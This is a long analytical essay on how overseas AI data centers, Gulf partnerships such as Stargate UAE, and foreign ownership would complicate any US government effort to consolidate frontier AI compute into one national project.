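# Overseas Data Centers and Foreign Investors as Limits on a Single US AI Project

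## What would one national AI project have to bring together?

A national AI project, as some forecasters and policy writers imagine it, is a government-led program that would direct the computing power of all the leading American AI companies toward one effort. The US government has not started such a project. The companies, or labs, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They develop and run their most capable models on frontier compute, meaning specialized AI chips and the data centers that house them. Some of this compute is in other countries, or soon will be, and foreign states and companies own shares in the labs. The best-known proponents and forecasters of a national project nonetheless tend to treat American compute as a single stock that Washington could gather if it chose to.

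### Where the idea comes from

The best-known version of the idea comes from *Situational Awareness*, a long 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. According to Fortune (2025), he meant it as the AI era's counterpart to the "Long Telegram", in which the diplomat George Kennan tried to warn American elites about the Soviet threat. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running some kind of program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. He expected a joint venture of the big cloud companies, the labs and the government, similar to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and did not think it had to involve literal nationalization. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress would pay for chips and power,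 and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location.

Aschenbrenner's main reason was security. He doubted any private company could keep its models out of the hands of Chinese intelligence, and he thought this alone might force the government to act. He also objected to chief executives holding what he regarded as a military weapon, and he feared competing labs would race through the most dangerous stage of development when they should slow down. He presented all this more as a prediction than a wish. Others have turned it into a proposal. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites a formal recommendation for a "Manhattan Project for AGI" from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

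*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a scenario in which a fictional leading lab, OpenBrain, competes with a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In August 2027, White House officials draft a contingency plan around the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put national defense orders first. They would use the law to take the trailing American companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%.

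In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the president does roughly this. He negotiates with the heads of the other labs, who accept a "soft nationalization" in return for places in the merged organization. He then shuts down the five trailing projects and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain. *AI 2027* does not recommend this course. Rodriguez and Cox report that the team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of what it thinks should happen instead, in which the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown.

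The Defense Production Act (DPA) has come up in a real dispute. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday, February 24, 2026, and threatened to invoke the act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by Friday. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, two limits that Rozenshtein says it had kept since it entered the defense market. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for vendors whose products it considers unsafe to rely on. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of such a lab, thinks it is still unclear how the DPA could have applied.

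The quarrel was about the terms on which the Pentagon could use a model. Nobody proposed to take a data center. It is therefore weak evidence about how a consolidation of compute would go, though good evidence that an administration will reach for the DPA when a lab resists. It also brought the subject out of specialist circles, as The Cairo Review observes in *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

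A national project would need researchers as well as computing hardware. jhallard argues that staying at the frontier depends heavily on the tacit knowledge of a small number of researchers, who can quit, and that coercion could drive them out. Chips are easier to move between users. jhallard estimates that the government could repurpose an existing data center within weeks if the receiving lab could get it running. That makes compute the most promising resource to consolidate by government order, but it is also the one most tied to a physical location.

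### What the two texts assume about compute

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that the West should "use every GPU we can find" and make sure the huge new clusters are built in the United States. He was particularly worried about companies' plans for data centers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). As The New Atlantis puts it in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he would rather not hand American secrets to "frenemies". His plan includes foreign partners (Britain for DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for the chip supply chain, and other democratic allies for their industry), but it does not address American machines already abroad.

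*AI 2027* places OpenBrain's data centers in the United States. Its campuses are "sprawled across the country", with fiber-optic cable linking them so closely that they work almost as one site. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, projects that AI will draw 60 gigawatts of power worldwide at the end of 2027, 50 of them in the United States. In the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues put the American share of world compute at 70% but leave 20 points of it, more than a quarter, outside the merged project. They exclude this compute because it sits in small clusters, serves critical purposes or would be too hard to gather and secure, and they do not give foreign location as a reason.

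The 70% figure has two descriptions. In a footnote it is the share of "the US as a whole", while in the August 2027 chapter of *AI 2027* it is the combined share of all US companies. An American company's data center in Bahrain counts toward the company total but not the national one, while an Emirati company's data center in Texas counts toward the national total but not the company one. The difference hardly matters in a story, but it matters a good deal to a president who wants to know which data centers the government could control by order.

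This picture was a fair approximation of where most machines were at the time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States, but cautions that location does not settle who uses it. In figures for 2026 from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, the United States has 87% of AI compute, China 11% and everyone else about 2%. A European projection that is also called *Compute Forecast* rejects the group's premise that all Western compute will be American.

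### Four parties to one data center

Location and ownership are only part of the difficulty, because up to four parties can have a hold on the same data center:

- the lab that uses the chips;
- the owner of the chips, often a hyperscaler, which is a company with a very large fleet of data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta or Oracle;
- the operator, which runs the site from day to day;
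- the host state, on whose territory it stands.

In the simplest case, one company fills the first three roles on American soil. SpaceXAI has mostly worked this way at its Colossus data centers in Memphis. But OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs with the most prominent models, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, estimates that the two labs together were using the equivalent of about 2.9 million H100s at the end of 2025. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as the common unit, and H100e is short for H100-equivalent.) Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to parent companies that own enormous numbers of chips, but the labs have to share them with advertising systems, cloud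 customers and other uses.

An AI company's models may run on computers owned by another company, even a competitor. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, roughly 300,000 H100e, from xAI, a direct competitor. Microsoft also offers OpenAI's models to its own customers through its cloud service. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but has no operational control over the machines.

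Who owns the machines determines whom the government has to deal with in a national project. An order to a lab that rents can redirect only the computing power the lab has a contract to use. An order to the hyperscaler covers the machines themselves, but it also affects every other customer using them, and Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Aschenbrenner accounted for this by including the cloud companies in his joint venture. *AI 2027* acknowledges in a footnote that OpenBrain gets its original 20% together with a large cloud provider, yet the merged project is created by a bargain between the president and the heads of rival labs. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that the bargain works because those executives accept token payments and do not sue. Data center owners, foreign shareholders and host governments would have to be just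 as cooperative.

Public sources don't clearly show even who owns a given chip. Epoch AI attributes ownership without strict legal or financial criteria. That is good enough for comparing companies, but a government lawyer drafting an order would need to know who holds title to a chip and who controls it.

Sorting data centers by place and by the nationality of the company in charge gives four cases, each of which already exists.

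| | US-owned | Foreign-owned |
|---|---|---|
| On US soil | Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses | Sites in Fort Worth, Texas, and upstate New York that Core42, a unit of the Emirati company G42, runs |
| Abroad | Amazon Web Services data centers in the Middle East, including one in Bahrain | G42's clusters of US-origin chips in the UAE |

The scenario was written with Project Rainier in mind. Epoch AI estimates that Rainier had the computing power of about 500,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025, a large share of all the computing power Anthropic used.

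The Core42 sites are small by comparison. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, puts them at 10 and 70 megawatts, at a time when OpenAI was using 1,900. The table's "foreign-owned" label is also rough, because it describes the company that runs a site, which may not own the land and buildings. For example, Core42 runs the New York campus, but TeraWulf, an American company, built it.

American-owned data centers abroad can be vulnerable both to attack and to pressure from host governments. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites in the Gulf region on March 1, 2026. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guard had picked the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. Brookings does not describe these as places where labs train frontier models,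 so the table includes them more for their legal position, as American-owned sites on foreign territory, than for their frontier compute. A host government may also have lawful powers to demand data or alter operations, and if a large part of the American AI industry came to depend on sites in its territory, the government could use them as leverage in a diplomatic dispute.

American influence over G42's clusters in the UAE depends on the chips and on what the two governments have agreed. The UAE Embassy says in *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* that G42 is piloting a monitoring system that gives US partners a real-time view of US-origin chips in the country. The embassy has an interest in making this sound reassuring, but even as described, the system lets Americans see what the chips are doing without entitling them to run anything on them. Soliman (2026) notes in *AI, the Gulf,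 and the US* that the country's largest data center, part of the Stargate initiative, is under construction in Abu Dhabi.

### What "consolidation" can mean

People who talk about consolidating or nationalizing AI have at least three aims in view, and they need different things from the law.

The government could direct how compute is used, letting the owners keep their data centers but putting the machines to work on the project's tasks. Aschenbrenner's joint venture is mostly of this kind. The government could also own the compute, or transfer it to a chosen company, as the president does in *AI 2027*. Schneier, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, wants public ownership for a different reason. He argues that if investors abandon the two labs, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control.

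The remaining aim is to keep others from using the compute. Shutting down the trailing labs' projects does this at home, and Aschenbrenner's call for a nonproliferation regime would extend it to the rest of the world. An idle data center is enough for a government that only wants to deny others compute, but it adds no computing power to the government's own project.

The power to command is the legal and practical ability to make a data center work for the national project. The power to deny is the ability to stop a data center from getting or lawfully using US chips, software or support. It doesn't give the project use of the data center.

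Either power needs a legal basis, and there are three main possibilities. Territorial jurisdiction depends on where a thing is, nationality jurisdiction on whose citizens or companies run it, and item-based jurisdiction on whose technology it contains. At Project Rainier, all three give Washington jurisdiction. The Core42 sites are on American soil, so Washington has territorial jurisdiction over them whoever the parent company is. Amazon is an American company, so Washington can give it orders at home about its data centers in the Gulf, but the host state has territorial jurisdiction over the buildings and can give its own orders. For G42's clusters in the UAE, Washington has only item-based jurisdiction, through the chips.

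## What is being built in the Gulf for US labs, and who controls it?

G42's most important project for an American lab is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data center it is building in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI. Stargate UAE is named after Stargate, the joint venture through which OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank build AI data centers. It is the first phase of the UAE–US AI Campus, a planned 5-gigawatt site that President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled in May 2025. Saudi Arabia has a similarly ambitious program under Humain, a company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. American companies take part in both countries, but what they own and run varies considerably by site.

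### Who does what at Stargate UAE

Chavez reports in *U.S. AI Statecraft* (2025) that G42 owns and funds Stargate UAE. G42's data center subsidiary, Khazna, constructs the buildings. Chavez expects OpenAI and other American companies to supply and run its models, software and cloud services. The other partners are Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and the network equipment maker Cisco.

Ownership of the chips is less certain. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user. It also says that, under the reported export deals, G42 "and/or" Oracle could buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, so an American company may own some of the hardware. Ownership would matter to a national project because, if G42 owns all the chips, the only American party with a direct claim on them is OpenAI, as a tenant.

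G42 is very close to the UAE government. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls the company, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, holds shares in G42, as do Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake. But a dispute between Washington and the owner of this data center would very probably also be a dispute with the Emirati government.

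### What stands there so far

Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings will have 200 megawatts of IT power (power for the computers themselves) and computing power equivalent to about 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It projected that they would be running by December 1, 2026. The latest satellite image used for that estimate is from November 2025, when both buildings were partly built.

On December 8, 2026, Khazna announced that it had finished construction of the two buildings, close to what was forecast. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site is now entering commissioning, the testing stage before a data center goes into service. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) adds that Khazna is about to deliver another 100 megawatts in Ajman, a smaller emirate to the northeast. American AI chips arrived in the UAE in May 2026, according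 to the UAE Embassy. The embassy also promised 500 megawatts at the campus by the end of the year, but the builder's own figure of 200 is safer to use. Stargate UAE is therefore probably adding little or nothing to OpenAI's compute yet. In mid-November, Epoch AI still put its working capacity at zero.

Epoch AI projects that the full gigawatt would provide about 2.0 million H100e at a capital cost of $37.9 billion, with a median date of January 2028. Compute would rise eightfold between the two stages but power only fivefold, presumably because the later buildings would get newer, more efficient chips. The full gigawatt would equal about 70% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together were using at the end of 2025.

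Epoch AI's estimate that the gigawatt will be complete in January 2028 now looks early. Its optimistic case assumed that eight more buildings would all start in December 2025 and take a year and a half each, which would complete the gigawatt by the third quarter of 2027. Epoch chose a later date because builders usually stagger such work. But Khazna was only mobilizing for the next phase in December 2026, a year after the assumed start. If the remaining buildings take as long as the first two did, the gigawatt will not be complete before the middle of 2028. The other 4 gigawatts of the campus have no comparable timetable, and the war with Iran has since made the plans for them less certain.

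### What the governments published, and what the press reported

The May 2025 agreement between the United States and the UAE is known partly from official texts, which contain few numbers, and partly from leaks. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced that G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. It also said that the computing capacity was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", and that the two governments would work together to check who the customers are.

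The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* commits the first gigawatt to "robust US security standards". It also includes a promise the Emiratis wanted, that the two governments will make it easier for UAE investment funds to invest in the United States. The UAE agreed to invest in American AI infrastructure as well as its own. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) refers to "dual investments". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (July 2026) describes the obligation as a commitment to "matching investments", which the UAE had just reaffirmed, but does not say how large the match must be or how anyone would measure it.

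American media widely reported that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until 2027, with a possible extension to 2030, according to Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans*. In the reports that Chavez collected, 400,000 of these would go each year to American companies building in the UAE, such as Microsoft and Oracle, and 100,000 to G42. Chavez calls the agreement preliminary. The licenses were expected to ban Chinese technology and personnel, require logs that auditors could check, and give the United States a right of inspection.

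Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (October 2025) reported that the administration had left G42 out of its first chip approvals, and that the company was arguing it could safely own the chips as well as house them. The next month, the Commerce Department gave G42 and Humain permission to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says the approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not list them. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, Soliman urged the department to publish the requirements so that companies could build to meet them.

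Soliman's memo also shows how small the first licenses were. A gigawatt needs roughly 500,000 of these chips, so 35,000 would use about 70 megawatts, or a third of the capacity of the two finished buildings. Even at the reported 100,000 chips a year, G42 could fill only 200 megawatts annually and would need five years to equip Stargate UAE from its own allotment. (Chavez gives a much lower requirement of about 100,000 chips per gigawatt, but that implies 10 kilowatts per chip, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures.) For Stargate UAE to be full by 2028, either American companies would have to bring in a large share of the chips or Washington would have to relax the limit on G42.

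In July 2026 the US temporarily relaxed its license requirement for advanced AI chips in the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register, lets Emirati government agencies and ten companies receive the chips there without a license. Eight of the companies are American (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI), and the other two are G42 and Core42. Anthropic is not included. The rule does not specify an annual quantity of chips. Everyone else in the country, including other state-owned corporations, still needs a license, but the Commerce Department promised to look favorably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

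The American companies' exemption has no end date, but G42 and Core42's expires on April 6, 2027. To keep it after that, they must either "become U.S. companies" or apply to the department again. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* summarizes a later Bloomberg report that G42 executives held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was a new corporate entity in the United States. G42 declined to comment, and Bloomberg's sources said nobody had made a final decision.

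Such a sale would help a national project more than any of the security conditions. An American owner would give Washington jurisdiction based on the owner's nationality as well as on the items in the data center, and Stargate UAE would then have about the same legal status as Amazon's data centers in the Gulf.

### Other ways to divide a data center

Microsoft has had a different arrangement with G42 since 2024, when it bought a minority stake for $1.5 billion and took a board seat. In September of that year, the US government approved chip exports to a facility that Microsoft operates in the UAE. G42 owns and maintains the building, while Microsoft runs its Azure cloud and the AI systems in a separate enclave inside. Four-fifths of the UAE's chip imports would reportedly go to American firms. That split would make sites like this most of what the UAE builds, though the published texts do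 not guarantee it.

The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which Chavez describes as a contract between companies, negotiated with the two governments' help. It binds G42 to American export law and to checks that exclude Chinese customers. A joint compliance committee is supposed to meet every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. The agreement's text is not public, but from what has been disclosed, it seems to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates, not G42's other AI projects. Microsoft has also considered keeping the chips and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in a physically and logically separate space, a "vault-within-a-vault".

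Stargate UAE had no equivalent agreement when Chavez wrote in October 2025, but the gap has since partly closed. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that, after the two governments met in March 2026, the State Department acknowledged G42's "already operational Regulated Technology Environment", a controlled setting for American chips. The department also said that continued access would depend on "demonstrable security compliance". The monitoring system that G42 is piloting is part of the same effort, but none of these measures would let the United States choose what work the chips are used for.

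Saudi Arabia has two data center arrangements, both through Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund and chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. In May 2025 Amazon Web Services and Humain agreed to invest more than $5 billion together in an "AI Zone", which Amazon will run with its own servers and services. That month Humain also agreed to buy Nvidia chips for data centers that it will run itself, starting with 18,000 GB300s for a planned 500-megawatt cluster. Saudi officials describe this second project as a sovereign asset for training national models, so it is unlikely to contribute much to an American lab unless Humain rents out capacity.

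| Project | Who holds the site | Who runs the AI systems | Known US safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42, which probably owns the chips too | OpenAI and other American firms, as planned | License conditions, monitoring of chips |
| Microsoft in the UAE | G42 | Microsoft | License conditions, assurance agreement |
| Amazon–Humain AI Zone | Not disclosed | Amazon | Export controls, Amazon's own compliance |
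| Humain's Nvidia data centers | Humain | Humain | License conditions |

The Amazon and Microsoft systems would be the easiest for Washington to direct, because American companies run them, and Humain's own data centers would be the hardest. Stargate UAE is somewhere in between, depending on how much of the daily operations OpenAI and Oracle take over from G42. That was still undecided when Chavez surveyed the deals.

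There is less public information on Saudi Arabia than on the UAE. Chavez found no government-to-government framework for AI there comparable to the Emirati one. By November 2025 the Commerce Department was referring to a "landmark" agreement with each country, and it licensed the same number of chips to Humain as to G42. Humain has much larger ambitions, aiming to process 7% of the world's AI workloads by 2030. In September 2026 it was still planning more than 6 gigawatts and was looking to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE costs about $38 billion per gigawatt, so $2.5 billion would pay for only a small fraction of Humain's plan.

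### The Iranian strikes and the redesign

The war that began in February 2026 has tested the Gulf's claim to be a safe place for such investments. Iran retaliated for American and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at neighbors that host American forces. In March it damaged three Amazon sites, two of them in the UAE, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, The Straits Times reports. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that presented Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map of where it was supposedly being built.

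Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has attacked it during the war. Air defenses that protect the base might also cover the data center, but a missile aimed at one could hit the other.

Reuters spoke to six people who knew about the UAE's response, including a US official. Four of them said the Emiratis would now probably replace the single 10-square-mile campus with a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment and underground construction. They were also considering putting the most sensitive facilities, such as those with military data, inside the mountains of the north and northeast. The first phase would go ahead at its current site, with some extra protection. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan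 was to a decision or how it would affect costs. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

So far the redesign seems to be an Emirati decision. The United States has an interest in the result, since an American lab is to use the first gigawatt and other American companies are supposed to use much of the rest. It may also end up defending the site, because it has forces nearby, but none of the published terms gives it a say in where the buildings go or how strong their roofs are. If the machines were in the United States, the government could move them to a safer place or pay the owner to do so, but in Abu Dhabi it would have to ask the Emiratis.

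Iran does not seem to have cared much who owned the data centers it targeted. It hit data centers owned by an American company and threatened one owned by an Emirati company with an American tenant. Transferring G42's chips to American owners would therefore improve Washington's legal position without making the chips safer, and might make them a more attractive target. Governments are most likely to pool compute for a national project during a crisis with an armed rival, which is also when the rival has most reason to attack the compute within its range.

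Spreading the computers across several sites would reduce the damage from any single strike, but large training runs work best on machines with very fast connections between them. Distances within the UAE are short, so G42 could link the sites with fiber-optic cable, though this would add expense and give attackers another target. A scattered network would run finished models nearly as well as a single campus, because that work needs much less coordination between sites.

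### American influence or Gulf leverage?

Writing for the Middle East Institute, Soliman, who supports the deals, argued that the chip approvals keep the Gulf "anchored to the American technology stack" as its AI industry grows, and that the United States needs foreign partners to build more total compute than China. On this view, the 35,000 chips mattered mostly because their approval set up a legal route for much larger sales.

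G42's behavior lends this some support. The company removed Huawei equipment and sold its holdings in Chinese technology companies around the time of the Microsoft deal. Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, called G42's monitoring system "unprecedented" at a congressional hearing in February 2026. G42 is now reportedly considering American majority ownership. TNW observes that each concession has brought the company only temporary permission, even though the UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

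The Democratic minority's staff on the Senate Banking Committee compiled a timeline of American concessions over the same two years. It includes a fast-track program for foreign investors, which Emirati officials welcomed, and the May 2025 repeal of a Biden-era rule that would have capped the UAE's chip imports. The repeal meant the country could receive three or four times as many chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July 2026 rule and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

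Some of this criticism concerns business ties to the Trump family. MGX, the investment company whose applications are to get favorable treatment, used a digital currency issued by a Trump family venture, World Liberty Financial, to pay for a $2 billion investment. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had bought 49% of the same venture shortly before Trump returned to office. Helberg denied that these purchases had anything to do with the chips, and no authority has found improper conduct. If the critics are right, these deals would help explain why the administration relaxed its terms without getting more control over the data centers in return.

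The way the July rule came about is a stronger sign of Gulf leverage. The Commerce Department justified the rule partly by the UAE's help in the war against Iran, and *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) connects it with the UAE's growing role in US strategy toward Iran. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon had approached the White House directly after the war began. It is hard for the US to refuse chips to a government whose bases and cooperation it needs, and it would be harder to fight that government over who controls a data center.

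Chavez takes a middle position, arguing that the deals could become models for spreading American technology under American rules, but may turn out to be American in name only without working oversight and continuing leverage. The main question is how long that leverage will last. At the end of 2026 Washington is in a strong position because G42 has two buildings in testing, a deadline in April, and a first phase that still needs most of its chips. If OpenAI comes to depend on a full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, a cutoff of chips or support would hurt OpenAI as well as the Emirati owner, and both would have reason to lobby against it.

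## Which other countries host compute for US labs?

Few of the large AI data centers that US companies have announced outside the Gulf are running yet. OpenAI has paused its British project and given up its direct claim on a Norwegian one. The largest operating site abroad that a US lab might be using is in Malaysia, but nobody has publicly identified its user.

None of these sites is as large as the biggest American ones. The five largest AI data centers that Epoch AI knows of are all in the United States, and the largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100 equivalents. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that all the major AI data centers publicly reported in Europe together have less computing power than Amazon's Project Rainier.

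| Site | Operator | User | Capacity | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | DayOne (chip owner unknown) | Unknown | 473 MW, 584,000 H100e | Running |
| Øvrebø, Norway | CoreWeave | Possibly OpenAI | 42 MW, 51,000 H100e | Running since July 2025 |
| Narvik, Norway | Nscale | Microsoft, and OpenAI through it | 92 MW, 265,000 H100e in the first stage | Under construction |
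| Sines, Portugal | Nscale | Microsoft | 12,600 chips, then 66,000 more | Larger order due from late 2027 |
| Stargate UK, north-east England | Nscale | OpenAI | 8,000 chips, up to 31,000 | Paused |
| Loughton, England | Nscale | None announced since Microsoft left | 50 MW, up to 90 MW | Delayed |
| HyperVault, India | Tata | OpenAI | 100 MW, up to 1 GW | Agreed in February 2026 |

### Malaysia

The Nusajaya site is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Its operator, DayOne, is a Singapore company that began as the international arm of the Chinese data center company GDS. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* puts the site's computing power at more than twice that of the first two buildings of Stargate UAE. About half of that estimate depends on Epoch AI's assumption that four of the ten buildings, which still looked slightly unfinished in the spring of 2026, would be in full use by October.

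The Nusajaya site in Johor may not serve American companies. Satellite images show cooling and power equipment, but as Epoch AI explains, they don't always show who owns the chips or who uses them. Fortune (2025) traced Johor's boom to the development of large language models in both the United States and China, so the tenant could just as well be Chinese, and counting the site as American frontier compute would be a guess.

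Johor has far more data center capacity in its pipeline, 8,542 megawatts, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens*. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in February 2026 that Malaysia had been limiting approvals for non-AI data centers for a year or two because of their demand for electricity and water, while still giving AI projects priority.

### Norway

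OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* describes a planned 230-megawatt site in Narvik, Norway, that was to have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips, would build the site and own it jointly with the Norwegian investor Aker. OpenAI was to be the first customer, taking about half the capacity.

OpenAI never signed the contract for the Stargate data center in Narvik, Norway. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed in April 2026 to rent more than 30,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips there, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment. OpenAI may still use the site. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* reports that OpenAI told CNBC it would now lease the capacity through Microsoft, and adds that this is cheaper.

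The change puts an American hyperscaler between OpenAI and the data center, which gives Washington one more company to deal with. It doesn't make the hardware American, since Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* lists Nscale as the likely owner of the chips. The Next Web (2026) reports that Eksfin, Norway's state export finance agency, is also among the lenders behind $790 million of debt for the project.

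No building at Narvik was running in July 2026. Epoch AI expected two to be fully operational by the end of the year. They would have slightly more computing power than the first stage of Stargate UAE and use less than half the electricity, presumably because Narvik will get newer chips. That date may be optimistic, because Nscale has pushed back completion of the whole campus, according to National Technology News' *Nscale raises $790m for AI datacentre buildout in Norway*, and the chips in Microsoft's April order are due in 2027.

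CoreWeave, the American cloud company, already runs a smaller site at Øvrebø in southern Norway. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists OpenAI as the site's user but marks this as speculative. This is the only working site in the table with a US lab as a suggested user.

### The United Kingdom

OpenAI announced Stargate UK with Nvidia and Nscale in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, and paused it seven months later. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), it said it would go ahead when conditions such as regulation and energy costs were right. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) identifies copyright rules for AI as part of the regulatory problem. OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans before a stock market listing, so British policy may not be the only reason for the pause.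 The project may not have been far along, since a Guardian investigation found that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before the announcement, according to a summary in Stan's *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (2026).

Microsoft and Nscale planned a data center in Loughton, Essex, in the UK, to house 23,040 Nvidia GB300 chips for Microsoft's Azure cloud. The opening had already slipped from 2026 to 2027 when Microsoft withdrew in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale's Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026) reports that the site has no other announced customer and that Nscale had heard it would not get enough power until the 2030s. *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) links the withdrawal to the wait for power, though Microsoft declined to comment.

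Google is taking over an Nscale data center in London, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*. So American demand for computing in Britain continues, but it has moved from a lab to a hyperscaler, as it did in Norway.

### India and other countries

In India, OpenAI has agreed to be the first customer of HyperVault, the data center business of Tata Consultancy Services. The deal starts at 100 megawatts and could expand to 1 gigawatt. HyperVault has since announced a campus of up to 1 gigawatt in Hyderabad. The Pioneer's *Tata group to build 1GW AI data centre campus in Hyderabad* (2026) says the campus is for "frontier AI companies" and hyperscalers, but doesn't name OpenAI as a tenant.

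OpenAI also has plans in South Korea. Phillips-Robins and colleagues knew of no major AI cluster operating there in June 2026, and they report that more than half of the country's power grid upgrades have run late in recent years. W.Media's *After UK exit, Stargate pulls out of Norway data center deal* (2026) lists Argentina among the countries where OpenAI has announced a Stargate project.

The hyperscalers build mostly at home too. *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race* (Christian, 2026) lists some of their largest AI projects, and the foreign ones are Google's in Visakhapatnam, India, and Microsoft's at Narvik and Loughton. All the Amazon projects listed are in the United States, as are the biggest known AI sites of Meta (Prometheus in Ohio) and Oracle (Stargate Abilene in Texas). Microsoft's next large site abroad will probably be in Sines, Portugal, where Nscale has promised Microsoft more than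 66,000 Rubin chips, according to The Next Web (2026).

Microsoft and Google also rent capacity from smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI chips, and some of that capacity is abroad. CoreWeave has 35 of its 41 cloud regions in the United States and the other six in Europe. Lambda, another American company, has 11 of its 16 regions in the United States, two in Japan, and one each in Germany, India and Israel. A region may contain a few racks or a whole campus, so these counts don't measure how much capacity a lab could lease.

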